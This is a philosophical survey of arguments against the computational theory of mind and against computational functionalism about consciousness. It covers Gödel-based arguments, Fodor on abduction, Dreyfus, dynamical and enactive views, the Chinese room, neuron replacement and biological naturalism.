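Even if philosophers agreed about what makes a brain compute and whether its states have to represent anything, they could still deny that people think by computing. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argue from a theorem of logic that no machine can match a human mathematician. Fodor, who did much to defend the theory, argued that computation can't explain how people choose between explanations. Other critics compare the mind to the governor of a steam engine, or hold that thinking depends on having a living body.

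### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further sentences from them based only on their form. A Turing machine can list everything such a system proves. The system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In 1931 Gödel showed that no consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic proves every truth about the whole numbers.

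For any such system F, Gödel constructed a sentence G about whole numbers that is true if and only if F does not prove it. If F proved G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists. That amounts to proving that G is false, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G, and G is true.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this result to argue that minds are not machines. His argument has three premises:

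1. If a person's mind is a machine, some formal system F proves exactly the sentences of arithmetic that the person can establish.
2. If F is consistent, F does not prove its sentence G.
3. The person can see that G is true.

The person can therefore establish something that F does not prove, and so can't be that machine. Lucas thought the same argument would work against any proposed machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that if he is right, the computational theory of mind is false.

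A natural response is to add G to F as a new axiom. Lucas replied that the enlarged system has its own unprovable sentence, and so does a machine that keeps adding such sentences forever. Turing had remarked that outdoing one machine doesn't mean outdoing them all. Lucas answered, correctly, that a mechanical mind would have to be some particular machine, so a person would only have to outdo that one.

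The second premise is Gödel's theorem. The first is true only of an idealised person with unlimited time and memory, since a real person establishes finitely many sentences in a lifetime and some machine could list exactly those. People also contradict themselves. Putnam suggested that we might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem doesn't apply. Lucas objected that one can prove anything in an inconsistent system, whereas people who notice a contradiction retract a claim. That is a good answer, but it shows only that people try to be consistent.

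The argument fails at the third premise. Gödel's reasoning establishes that *if* F is consistent, G is true, and F proves that conditional too. To conclude G, the person has to know that F is consistent, which F itself can't prove if it is consistent, by Gödel's second theorem. Lucas thought that people can reasonably assert their own consistency on informal grounds, because thought would be impossible otherwise. But trusting your own reasoning is different from knowing that a particular formal system is consistent. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that a system that captured our reasoning might be as complex as the brain, and that we couldn't tell by introspection that it was ours. Someone who saw it written out might not know whether it contained a contradiction.

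Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, illustrates how much Lucas's argument requires. Take a standard set of axioms for arithmetic and add the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The new system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote, mathematicians had been trying to settle the hypothesis for more than 150 years, and they had not been able to do so by looking at the axioms. Anyone who could tell whether *every* formal system is consistent could answer all questions of this type, which no Turing machine can do. Lucas can't assume that people have this ability, because that is what he set out to prove.

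### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew the more cautious conclusion that either no machine matches an idealised human mind, or there are mathematical truths that no human mind could ever prove, or both. Suppose that some machine proves exactly the mathematical sentences that the idealised mind could prove. If all those sentences are true, the machine's formal system is consistent. The statement that it is consistent is then a truth that the machine can't prove, so the mind can't prove it either. Gödel called the disjunction a mathematically established fact. He believed that the mind surpasses every machine, but he didn't think he could prove it.

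Koellner restates the argument in a formal system called EAT, which has axioms for arithmetic, truth and what the idealised mind can prove. The axioms favour Lucas. For example, the idealised mind knows every truth of elementary logic, including those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of EAT. The logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson worked out which versions of the claim that the mind is a machine are consistent with EAT.

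| Claim | Consistent with EAT? |
|---|---|
| Some machine proves exactly what the idealised mind can prove | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The idealised mind knows that some machine does so | Yes (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine of which the idealised mind knows this | No (Reinhardt) |

Under EAT, then, an ideal mathematician could be a machine and even know it, but could not know which machine. Koellner suspects that people who thought they had refuted mechanism had refuted only the claim in the last row.

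Penrose, a physicist, published a version of Lucas's argument in 1989 and a new argument in 1994 (restated in Penrose 1996). In the new argument, a mathematician supposes that their methods of proof are exactly those of a formal system F. Since those methods are sound, meaning that they lead only to truths, F must be sound. Adding the supposition to F as an axiom gives a larger system, F′, which must also be sound. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, but F′ can't prove it. The mathematician, however, has derived it from the same supposition, and so can prove something that F′ can't. This argument is better than Lucas's because it doesn't require anyone to inspect F and see that it is consistent.

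Chalmers thinks Penrose's mistake is to assume that mathematicians can be certain of their own soundness. Consider a sentence that is true if and only if a certain mathematician does not believe it. If she believed it, it would be false and she would be unsound. So if she is certain that she is sound, she can conclude that she doesn't believe it, and therefore that it is true. But then she does believe it, which contradicts her conclusion that she doesn't. This happens whether or not she is a machine, so Penrose can't attribute the contradiction in his own argument to the assumption that she is one.

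Penrose replied that the trouble disappears if we consider only sentences stating that a certain Turing machine never halts, because Chalmers's sentence is not of that kind. Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018) examines Penrose's new argument in a formal system with a more flexible notion of truth. The argument is invalid in that system, which neither proves nor refutes either half of Gödel's disjunction. According to *Penrose New Argument and Paradox*, no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of the argument. A related argument works in one theory, but only because of what the paper calls a pathological feature.

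Penrose also proposed that the brain relies on physical processes that no Turing machine can simulate, perhaps involving quantum gravity in microtubules, which are tiny structures inside cells. Chalmers notes that anyone who rejects his logical argument has little reason to accept this proposal.

### Choosing between explanations

Fodor's argument concerns something that everybody does. You come home, the kitchen light won't come on, and you conclude that the bulb has burnt out. Philosophers call this abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) and again in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) that classical computationalism can't account for it. One can set out the argument as follows:

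1. Classical mental processes respond only to the local form of a mental sentence, that is, to which symbols it contains and how they are arranged.
2. To judge which explanation is best, people rely on global features, such as which explanation is simplest given everything else they believe.
3. A sentence's local form does not determine its global features.

The kitchen light illustrates the third premise. Suppose we measure simplicity by counting the separate assumptions that each explanation needs.

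| What else you believe | Assumptions if the bulb has burnt out | Assumptions if there is a power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 1 | 1 |
| The oven clock is dark and the fridge is silent | 3 | 1 |
| The hall lamp is on | 1 | 2 |

In the second row, a burnt-out bulb doesn't explain the clock and the fridge, so you also need to assume that they have failed. In the third row, the power cut explanation needs a further assumption, such as that the hall lamp has a battery. The mental sentence THE BULB HAS BURNT OUT contains the same symbols in every row, but whether it is the simpler explanation depends on your other beliefs. It is also hard to predict which beliefs will matter, and an important one could be that you forgot to pay an electricity bill last month.

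The first premise is too strong. Each rule of the unary adder responds to a single square, but the machine's final output depends on the number of strokes on the whole tape. A program could likewise go through all of a person's stored beliefs one at a time and count the assumptions in the table. Fodor knew this, and replied that a mind that had to consult everything it believed would never finish.

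The worry about time is serious. Checking whether a hundred independent beliefs are consistent with a truth table would take 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰. At a billion rows per second, that is some 40 trillion years. There are much better methods, though nobody knows one that is fast in every case. But this changes Fodor's argument from a claim that computation can't respond to global features at all to a claim that it can't do so quickly enough. Brains have limited time too, so if people do take all their beliefs into account, how they manage it is a mystery on any theory.

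Perhaps people don't consider everything they believe when they look for an explanation. Fodor's best examples of global reasoning came from science, where many people may spend decades on one question. Someone wondering why the kitchen is dark might easily forget to check the fridge. Many psychologists think that people consider only the few beliefs that come to mind and use rules of thumb to choose between explanations. Fodor objected that people would first have to work out which beliefs and rules of thumb are relevant, which again requires abduction. But it wouldn't require abduction if memory selected them automatically. Seeing a dark kitchen could bring other kitchen appliances to mind by association, without any reasoning about relevance. We don't yet know whether such a process would bring up the right beliefs often enough to explain how well people do.

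Even if Fodor is right about classical computation, other kinds may do better. In Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network, all the verbs shared the same weights, so learning one verb could affect what the network did with many others. Large language models likewise have no list of separate beliefs to search. Their answers depend on the whole prompt at once and on weights that reflect an enormous amount of other text. If you describe the dark clock and the silent fridge to one, it will normally suggest a power cut, and if you add that the hall lamp is on, it will suggest something else. This is good evidence that a computing system can do a lot of everyday abduction in a reasonable time. But it gives little support to Fodor's own theory of reasoning, since it doesn't show that the models do this by manipulating mental sentences, or that people do it the same way.

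### Dreyfus on common sense and skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a related objection in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI researchers then hoped to give machines common sense by storing facts and rules. Dreyfus argued that this could never be enough, because one also has to know when a rule applies. If a guest says that it's cold in here, a good host closes the window, but not if the guest is admiring the wine cellar or the room is full of smoke. One can add rules for these exceptions, but those rules will have exceptions too. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this regress because they have bodies, needs and experience of familiar situations, so they simply see what matters.

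He and his brother Stuart made a similar claim about skill. A new driver may follow a rule to change gear at a certain speed, while an experienced driver changes gear when it feels right. To test whether experts calculate, the brothers had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play at about five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker player, which suggests that he wasn't consciously working through moves. But computationalists don't claim that people are conscious of the computations. Sternberg's students couldn't observe their own memory searches, and a trained network classifies things without consulting any stated rules.

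Several of Dreyfus's claims about machines have turned out to be false. In 1972 he argued that no program could translate ordinary language, solve riddles or recognise varied and distorted patterns, because these tasks depend on the situation and not on explicit rules. Computers now do all three well. He contrasted the insight of chess masters with the laborious searching of chess programs, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining as many as 200 million positions a second. In the 1990s Dreyfus was more hopeful about neural networks but still argued that a network would need a humanlike body and needs to generalise as people do. Language models, which have neither, generalise in recognisably human ways across a wide range of subjects, although they learned from text written by people who had both.

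He was right about hand-written rules. The programs that succeeded at translation and pattern recognition learned from examples. This counts against the view, held by some classical computationalists, that common sense is a large collection of explicit rules. But a network that learns from examples is also computing.

### Watt's governor

James Watt used a governor to keep his steam engines running at a constant speed. The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that the mind may be more like this device than like a Turing machine. He began by imagining a computational governor, which would repeat these steps:

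1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure and calculate how far to move the valve.
4. Move the valve and return to step 1.

Watt's governor has no such steps. As Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, describes it, the flywheel turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a weight at the end. The faster the spindle turns, the further the arms swing outwards, and a linkage from the arms closes the steam valve. If the load increases and the engine slows down, the arms drop, the valve opens and the engine speeds up again. The arms obey a differential equation, which gives the rate at which their motion changes:

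d²θ/dt² = s² cosθ sinθ − (g/l) sinθ − r dθ/dt

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, s is the speed of the spindle, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and r depends on friction. When the arms settle at a constant angle, the equation reduces to cosθ = g/(l s²). For arms half a metre long, this gives the following angles.

| Turns per minute | Settled angle of the arms |
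|---|---|
| 50 | 44° |
| 60 | 60° |
| 70 | 69° |

But the arms rarely have time to settle, because they and the engine's speed keep affecting each other. Van Gelder concluded that the arms don't represent the speed and that the governor doesn't compute. He then argued for the dynamical hypothesis, that thinking, too, consists of quantities in the brain, the body and the surroundings that continuously influence one another. On this view, the best explanations of thinking will use differential equations instead of algorithms.

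The best evidence for it comes from movement. Hold up both index fingers and wag them so that one bends while the other straightens. If you speed up, your fingers will suddenly switch to bending and straightening together. Scott Kelso and colleagues explained this with an equation for φ, the difference in phase between the fingers, which is 0° when they bend together and 180° when they alternate:

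dφ/dt = −a sinφ − 2b sin2φ

Both patterns satisfy the equation, since the right-hand side is zero at 0° and at 180°. But near 180°, a small disturbance dies away only if b is greater than a/4. The ratio of b to a falls as the fingers speed up, so at some point the alternating pattern becomes unstable and only the other remains stable. This explains the switch without including a command to switch. The equation also implies that the fingers will wobble more just before the switch, and experiments have confirmed this.

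### Can both descriptions be true?

Van Gelder's premise that the governor represents nothing is open to dispute. Bechtel argued in 1998 that the angle of the arms represents the speed, because the valve has to respond to the speed and can do so only through the arms. This critique half persuaded even an admirer of van Gelder's argument, who discusses it in *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015). The arms take time to settle, but that seems a weak reason to disagree with Bechtel, because a thermometer does too and we still say that it shows the temperature.

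But van Gelder's narrow use of "computation" matters more than the dispute about representation. Eliasmith points out that van Gelder identifies computation with the symbol manipulation that Newell and Simon described, and therefore counts connectionist networks as non-computational. Nearly all connectionists think their networks compute, and many see no conflict in also describing them with differential equations. Similarly, the waves of activity in the fly's navigation circuit change continuously as the fly turns, and they compute by adding vectors.

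A digital computer can also be described both as a dynamical system and as computing. An engineer can describe the changing voltages in an adding circuit with differential equations, and a programmer can describe the same circuit as adding two numbers. So the mind could be a dynamical system and still compute. Van Gelder needs the stronger claim that the dynamical description explains thinking and the computational one doesn't. The dynamical description alone may explain how people wag their fingers, but it is much less plausible that it alone explains how someone works out that there must be a power cut.

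Van Gelder's main example of a higher mental process was a model of decision-making by Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend. Eliasmith objects that the version van Gelder relied on deals only with the decision to eat, and that Busemeyer and Townsend themselves describe their theory in terms of computations that a neural system carries out. Van Gelder also allowed that dynamical models may contain representations, which makes them harder to distinguish from connectionist models. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell sensibly holds that a full account of thinking will need both computational and dynamical descriptions. In *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, she says the important problem is to understand how structures that process information can arise in complex dynamical systems.

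Dynamicists have a better point about time. A Turing machine's table determines the order of its steps but not how long they take, while a differential equation specifies how fast things change. *place of time in cognition* (2020) explains the dynamicists' complaint that symbolic models need extra assumptions about timing to describe processes that always happen in real time. That is true, but the extra assumptions can be testable. Sternberg's model became a theory of human memory only when he gave each comparison a duration of 38 milliseconds, which other psychologists could then check. Engineers also specify how long each step may take in the program that fires a car's airbag, because the right answer is useless if it comes a second late. A computational theory of how a person catches a ball or holds a conversation must also specify how long its steps take.

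### Catching a ball without predicting where it will land

Philosophers and psychologists who think that computationalists neglect the body often use the example of catching a ball. A fielder who sees a ball fly up towards her could estimate its speed and direction, calculate where it will land and run there. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman noticed that she could do something much simpler. Suppose the ball stays in the air for 4 seconds and lands 60 metres from the batter. At each moment, the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder is the tangent of the angle at which she has to look up.

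| Where the fielder stands | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the ball will land | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| 10 metres too close to the batter | 0.42 | 0.98 | 2.94 |
| 10 metres too far back | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

If she is in the right place, the tangent rises at a steady rate. If it rises faster and faster, the ball will land behind her, and if it rises more and more slowly, the ball will land in front. The figures ignore air resistance and the fielder's own height. If she runs backwards or forwards to keep the rise steady, she will arrive where the ball comes down without having to calculate its path.

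If people catch balls this way, theories that say they predict the landing point are wrong. But the fielder still has to detect whether the rise is speeding up and adjust her running to suit, which is computation in Colombo and Piccinini's generic sense. The example is therefore better evidence about which computation people perform than about whether they compute at all. The method also works only while the ball is in view. People can decide today how to travel to a match next month, when they can't yet see anything to keep steady by moving. Colombo and Piccinini accept that an adequate computational theory has to accommodate the mind's dependence on its surroundings, and they treat this as unfinished work.

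### The enactive objection

Enactivists go further than other defenders of embodiment. In *The Embodied Mind*, Varela, Thompson and Rosch held that a living thing makes sense of its surroundings by acting in them, according to what it needs to stay alive, and that its mind does not build an inner picture of a ready-made world. Sugar, for example, is food for a bacterium only because the bacterium can metabolize it. Many enactivists conclude that describing the mind as processing representations is a basic mistake.

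Hutto, Myin and colleagues (2019), in *The cognitive basis of computation*, find no compelling evidence that brains compute, and suggest that computation may instead depend on cognition. They begin with Turing's remark that people normally compute by writing symbols on paper. One can argue from this that brains don't compute, because computing is something people do with symbols whose use they have learned from one another, and neurons have no such symbols. On this view, computing is one of the things that thinking people have learned to do.

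The fact that people were the first to do long division doesn't show that only people, or machines that people have made, can compute. The unary adder works whether or not anyone understands its symbols, and Chalmers and Piccinini don't mention social practices in their accounts of implementation. Hutto and colleagues could reject those accounts, but they would then need another explanation of why silencing particular cells in the fly changes its travel signal just as expected if the circuit adds vectors. Miłkowski argues more generally that nearly all the popular objections to computationalism rest on uncharitable readings of it. He takes the theory to claim that the brain is a mechanism that processes information and that thinking requires this, which is compatible with thinking also requiring a body.

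Enactive objections also differ in how far they conflict with computationalism. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) separates several versions. The paper is about whether digital machines could be conscious, but the same distinctions apply to thinking. On one version, no Turing machine can compute the interaction between an organism and its surroundings. That would refute classical computationalism, but nobody has shown it to be true of any human ability. On another, the mind depends on analog processes that a digital computer can only imitate. Computationalists can accept this, since analog computation is computation. Computation becomes the wrong kind of explanation only on a further version, which makes being alive essential to having a mind.

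Computationalists can agree with much of that version too. The need to stay alive may well explain why animals have goals and why food and danger matter to them, but it doesn't explain how a scrub jay works out which of its hidden worms have gone bad, or how a fly combines its heading with its drift. Computational theories were meant to answer questions about how animals do such things. To show that they can't, enactivists would have to find an ability that a living thing has and a system with the same computational organisation would lack, and explain what being alive contributes to it.

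## Would running the right program be enough for understanding and consciousness?

The computational theory of mind leaves open whether a machine that shared a person's computational organisation and did everything the person does would understand or feel anything. Even if thinking is computation, a mind may need more than the right computation. For example, one could hold that people do arithmetic by computing, but that feeling pain also requires a living body.

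Computational functionalists need a further argument for their claim that the right computation is enough for understanding and consciousness. Conscious experience is the hardest case. The philosopher Thomas Nagel described a creature as conscious if there is something it is like to be it. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth accepts that computers play a version of chess, because intelligence is largely about what a system can do. He argues that consciousness isn't primarily about doing things, so a machine could in principle be intelligent without being conscious.

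### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that running a program isn't enough even for understanding. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in strings of characters, and the rulebook tells him which strings to pass back, identifying every character by its shape. Although he doesn't know it, the incoming strings are questions about a story, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he still doesn't understand Chinese.

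Searle later reduced the argument to three premises, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* discusses as his "derivation from axioms":

1. Programs are purely syntactic. They specify operations on symbols by shape and order.
2. Minds have semantic contents. Thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.

John Searle concluded that running a program is not sufficient for having a mind. He accepted that some machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines of a special kind and held that anything else with the same causal powers could think too.

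Chalmers objects that the conclusion doesn't follow. A recipe is also purely syntactic, and syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, but a cake baked from the recipe can still be crumbly. Likewise, a program is a string of symbols, but a machine that runs it is a physical thing in which some events cause others. Searle could reply that his third premise covers running programs as well as written ones. But then the premise is nearly the same as his conclusion, and his argument depends entirely on the Chinese room thought experiment.

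### The system, the robot and the simulated brain

Supporters of the "systems reply" say that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the characters, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the system, he argued, but still wouldn't understand Chinese.

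Searle's answer to the systems reply assumes that if the man doesn't understand, nothing he produces by following the rules does either. A defender of the reply can deny that. If you ask the man in English what the story was about, he has no idea, but if you ask in Chinese, you get the right answer. If there is a mind that understands the Chinese questions, it isn't his, and we can learn little about it from his ignorance. Searle thought this desperate, and he was right that the systems reply gives no positive reason to believe in a second mind, but he needed to show that there isn't one.

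The example also makes the work look easier than it would be. If the program took a trillion steps to answer a question, a man who did one step per second would need over 30,000 years. Our intuitions about shuffling a few slips of paper are a poor guide to a process of that size.

The "robot reply" adds a camera and arms, so that things in the world cause the symbols. Searle answered that the camera would only send the man more symbols, and he wouldn't know where they came from. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) point out in *From Maps to Metabolism* that Searle also thought the reply gives up the claim that thinking is only symbol manipulation. The reply does give up the claim that a program is enough by itself. But Burge and other externalists already held that a thought about water depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, and this is compatible with the view that thinking is computation.

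In the "brain simulator reply", the program imitates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined the man running this program with water pipes, opening and closing valves that correspond to synapses. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because they would reproduce only the formal pattern of the brain's activity and not its causal powers. This is his least convincing answer, because no single neuron understands Chinese either. The same reasoning would suggest that brains don't understand unless they have some relevant power that the pipes lack, and Searle didn't say what that power is.

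### A nation organised like a brain

Ned Block's "Troubles with Functionalism" (1978) applies a similar test to experience. Block imagined giving everyone in China a two-way radio and a simple set of instructions, so that together they control an artificial body just as your neurons control yours. If functionalism is true, the nation should be able to feel pain. Block thought there was at least a strong initial reason to doubt that it would feel anything.

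His argument assumes that the nation has your functional organisation, which is harder to achieve than it sounds. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so each of 1.4 billion people would have to do the work of about sixty neurons. At one second per neuron, a step that takes the brain a few milliseconds would take the nation a minute. If recognising a picture takes a hundred steps, the nation would need more than an hour and a half. Kanai and Ma (2026) argue in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* that many bizarre cases like this one fail to reproduce the brain's timing or its internal mechanisms, so functionalists needn't count them as conscious.

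Block could imagine faster people. His other premise is that such a nation would have no experience, and the only evidence for this is that the idea of a nation having experience seems absurd. A brain would also seem unlikely to have feelings if we didn't know that it did. Block's answer was that we know this about brains from our own case but have no such knowledge about nations. That is a fair reason to doubt that the nation feels anything, but not to be confident that it feels nothing.

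### Replacing neurons with chips

Chalmers gave the best-known positive argument in 1995. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with silicon chips until your brain is entirely silicon. Each chip responds to every input exactly as the neuron would have, so you behave normally throughout. If a silicon brain has no experience, your experience must have either vanished suddenly or faded away.

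If your experience vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron out of billions would have ended it, which is hard to believe. If it faded, then halfway through the replacement you might look at a ripe tomato and experience only a faint pink while sincerely saying that you saw bright red. You would be rational and attentive, yet badly wrong about nearly everything you were experiencing. Chalmers found this implausible too, and concluded that your experience would not change.

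He added a variation in which a surgeon installs a silicon copy of part of your visual system, with a switch between the copy and the original. If the neurons gave you an experience of red and the chips gave you one of blue, the tomato's apparent colour would change each time the switch was flipped, but you would never notice because your judgements would stay the same.

Chalmers concluded that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same kind of experience. He regards this as a law of nature, not an explanation of why there is any experience, and he thinks we can coherently conceive of a duplicate that has no experience. Combined with his account of implementation, the law implies that running the right computation is enough for experience.

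Seth reports Block's objection that the argument begs the question, since experience would change during the operation if it depends on living tissue. Seth adds that the person needn't notice, since people often miss large changes in what they see. That comparison is weak, because people mostly miss changes they aren't attending to, whereas Chalmers's patient can stare at the tomato. But the chips guarantee that the patient will report no change whether or not there is one, so performing the operation wouldn't settle the question. Chalmers has to assume that a rational, attentive person can't be so wrong about their own experience. Someone who thinks experience needs living tissue has a reason to reject that assumption in this unusual case.

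Perhaps the chips are also impossible. Seth cites Cao's work on how closely a neuron's signalling depends on its chemistry, and a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels which suggests that some spikes help protect the neuron from damaging forms of oxygen. A chip has no such damage to avoid, but to replace the neuron it would still have to fire when the neuron would have. Seth acknowledges that these difficulties don't prove a silicon replacement impossible. But if only something very like a neuron can do a neuron's job, Chalmers's law could be true without making conscious silicon possible.

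### Can idle machinery matter?

Chalmers avoids the conclusion that rocks compute by requiring that a computing system would also have responded correctly to other inputs. In 1989 the philosopher Tim Maudlin used a requirement of this kind to argue against computational functionalism.

The unary adder can illustrate his argument. A device that only replays the fourteen moves the adder makes in adding two and three isn't an adder, because it would make the same moves whatever was on the tape. We could attach fourteen spare adders, one for each move, each held in the state the original adder would be in at that point. If the scanned square contains an unexpected symbol, the spare for that move takes over and finishes the sum. The whole device can then add any two numbers, but when the tape reads 11+111, none of the spares does anything.

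Maudlin described a more elaborate device, Olympia, for a program that supposedly produces experience. With its spare machinery connected, Olympia runs the program, so computational functionalists have to say it is conscious. If someone jams the spare machinery, Olympia only replays a fixed series of movements, but everything that happens during the run is the same. Maudlin assumed that machinery that does nothing can't affect experience. So if Olympia is conscious with the spare machinery connected, it must also be conscious with it jammed, even though it isn't running the program. Running the program therefore isn't what makes it conscious.

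Bishop relies on a similar assumption in arguing that transitions that never happen can't affect experience. Kanai and Ma accept that idle machinery doesn't count, but deny that this refutes computational functionalism. They require that the parts that would respond to other inputs also help produce what actually happens. An ordinary adder meets this requirement, because the head that adds two and three would also add four and one. By this test, Olympia never performs the relevant computation, because its spare parts don't contribute to what actually happens.

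This restriction seems reasonable, but it requires a way to tell which parts are idle. A neuron that stays silent during a particular thought sends no signals, much like a spare adder. Its silence may still affect other neurons, and many of the brain's responses to other inputs depend on neurons that are silent now. Computational functionalists have to include those neurons while still excluding Olympia's spares.

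### Storms and calculators

Searle remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, and asked why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand. Alexander Lerchner (2026) similarly points out in *The Abstraction Fallacy* that a computer can simulate photosynthesis accurately without making a single molecule of glucose.

A reader's comment on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really does add and multiply, because simulating a computation is a way of performing it. So before we apply the slogan that a simulation is not the thing, we need to know whether experience is more like rain or addition. Seth agrees that a simulated brain would be sure to have experience only if computation were enough for experience, which is the point in dispute.

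The claim that a simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person doesn't help, because, as Seth points out, it assumes that the simulated person can feel something.

Kanai and Ma argue that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation should identify a relevant structure that it lacks. That is a fair demand, but computational functionalists must also explain why only the structures they have chosen matter. Kanai and Ma assume that experience depends only on causal organisation, and from this they prove that a simulation with the same causal organisation as a brain has the same experience. They acknowledge that the proof follows almost immediately from their definitions and that the result depends mostly on the assumption.

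### Does consciousness require life?

Seth's own view is biological naturalism, which holds that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He starts from the theory that perception is the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals. The brain also makes guesses about the inside of the body, mainly to keep the body alive. When you stand up, for example, your blood pressure has to rise in time to keep you from fainting. Seth thinks this helps explain why emotions feel good or bad, while visual experience mostly concerns objects in space.

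Each cell, including each neuron, also maintains itself by constantly rebuilding its own parts. A computer doesn't produce itself in this way. Seth concludes that we can't separate what a living thing does from what it consists of as cleanly as we can separate software from hardware.

Seth supports this with the idea of "mortal computation", which he credits to Geoffrey Hinton and others. Ordinary software is "immortal" because it can outlast any particular machine, but keeping every 1 and 0 exact takes energy. Seth argues that brains are too energy-efficient to work like this, so any computations they perform are probably inseparable from the material brains are made of. This is a good reason to think that the brain doesn't compute as a laptop does, but a weaker reason to think that a less efficient machine couldn't perform an equivalent computation.

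The connection between experience and staying alive may explain a good deal about human feelings, but it doesn't follow that only things with a life to maintain could feel anything. Seth himself says it is easier to defend the claim that we can understand human experience only in light of our nature as living things. The stronger claim, that consciousness depends on life, needs a property that living things have and computers can't. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, complains more broadly that biological naturalists don't always make clear which property they mean or why it matters.

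### Does computation need an interpreter?

Lerchner, who works at Google DeepMind, tries to avoid the need for such a property. He thinks we can rule out consciousness through computation alone by examining what computation is. His argument has four main steps:

1. A system computes only if its states belong to a finite alphabet of meaningful symbols.
2. Physical processes don't come with an alphabet. Someone, whom Lerchner calls a "mapmaker", has to treat 2.0 volts and 2.1 volts as the same symbol.
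3. Only an agent with experience can do this, because it requires concepts and concepts come from experience.
4. Computation therefore presupposes experience and can't be what produces it.

Lerchner grants that a transistor settles into stable voltages without anyone's help, but denies that this makes the voltages symbols. He points out that the same series of voltages could stand for a melody, the melody played backwards or a list of share prices. He says an artificial system could be conscious, but only because of its physical constitution, never because of its program.

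Chalmers and Piccinini would reject the first step, since they think a machine can compute with symbols that mean nothing. Even if Lerchner is right about the word "computation", a functionalist can do without it and say that the machine's causal organisation produces experience. Lerchner answers that the chip would then have to be capable of experience because of its material, whatever program it ran. That doesn't follow, because different programs put the same chip through different patterns of physical causes and effects, and experience might depend on the pattern.

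Ma and Kanai (2026) develop this reply in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, a companion to their paper on simulation. They accept that labels such as "melody" depend on an interpreter, and that changing a label never changes what we should expect the machine to do. But they argue that a claim about the machine's causal organisation predicts what will happen if we change one of the parts, so unlike a label, it can be wrong about the machine.

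A small example from Kanai and Ma shows the difference. A machine has two parts, x and y, which can each be 0 or 1, and it receives an input u at each step. Its rules are

xₜ₊₁ = yₜ  and  yₜ₊₁ = xₜ ⊕ uₜ

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1, and otherwise 0. The machine's output is x. In this run, both parts start at 0 and the input is 1 followed by 0s.

| Step | Input | x, y in the normal run | x, y if someone sets y to 0 at step 1 |
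|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

A lookup table that stored the correct output for every series of inputs would behave just like the machine. But the table needn't have any part that works like y, so there may be nothing in it to set to 0. This difference exists whether or not anyone interprets x and y. If consciousness depends on internal loops like the machine's, the machine could have something relevant to consciousness that the table lacks, although neither is plausibly conscious.

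Bishop and Nasuto side with Lerchner but think that earlier critics made his main points. They trace his distinction between map and territory to Alfred Korzybski, who wrote in 1933 that the map is not the territory. They find his distinction between simulating and producing a mind in Searle. They also compare Searle's answer to the robot reply with Lerchner's argument that giving a computer sensors and limbs wouldn't make it conscious, because its program would still handle only symbols. Bishop and Nasuto themselves think consciousness depends on metabolism and the way living things organise themselves, but they leave open the possibility of artificial consciousness.

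They also argue that the appeal to causal organisation still requires an interpreter to decide where the system ends and which differences count as different states, because the physical facts don't settle this. Taken by itself, this objection would also make the heart's pumping depend on an interpreter, since anatomists have to decide where the heart ends and the blood vessels begin. But the heart would pump blood whatever they decided.

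The objection has more force against a theory of consciousness. Ma and Kanai concede that their method gives an observer-independent answer only after researchers have chosen a boundary and a set of possible interventions. Experiments can show that some choices are bad, but several good ones may remain. Whether someone is in pain doesn't depend on which choice a scientist prefers, so computational functionalists need a principle for identifying the right one.

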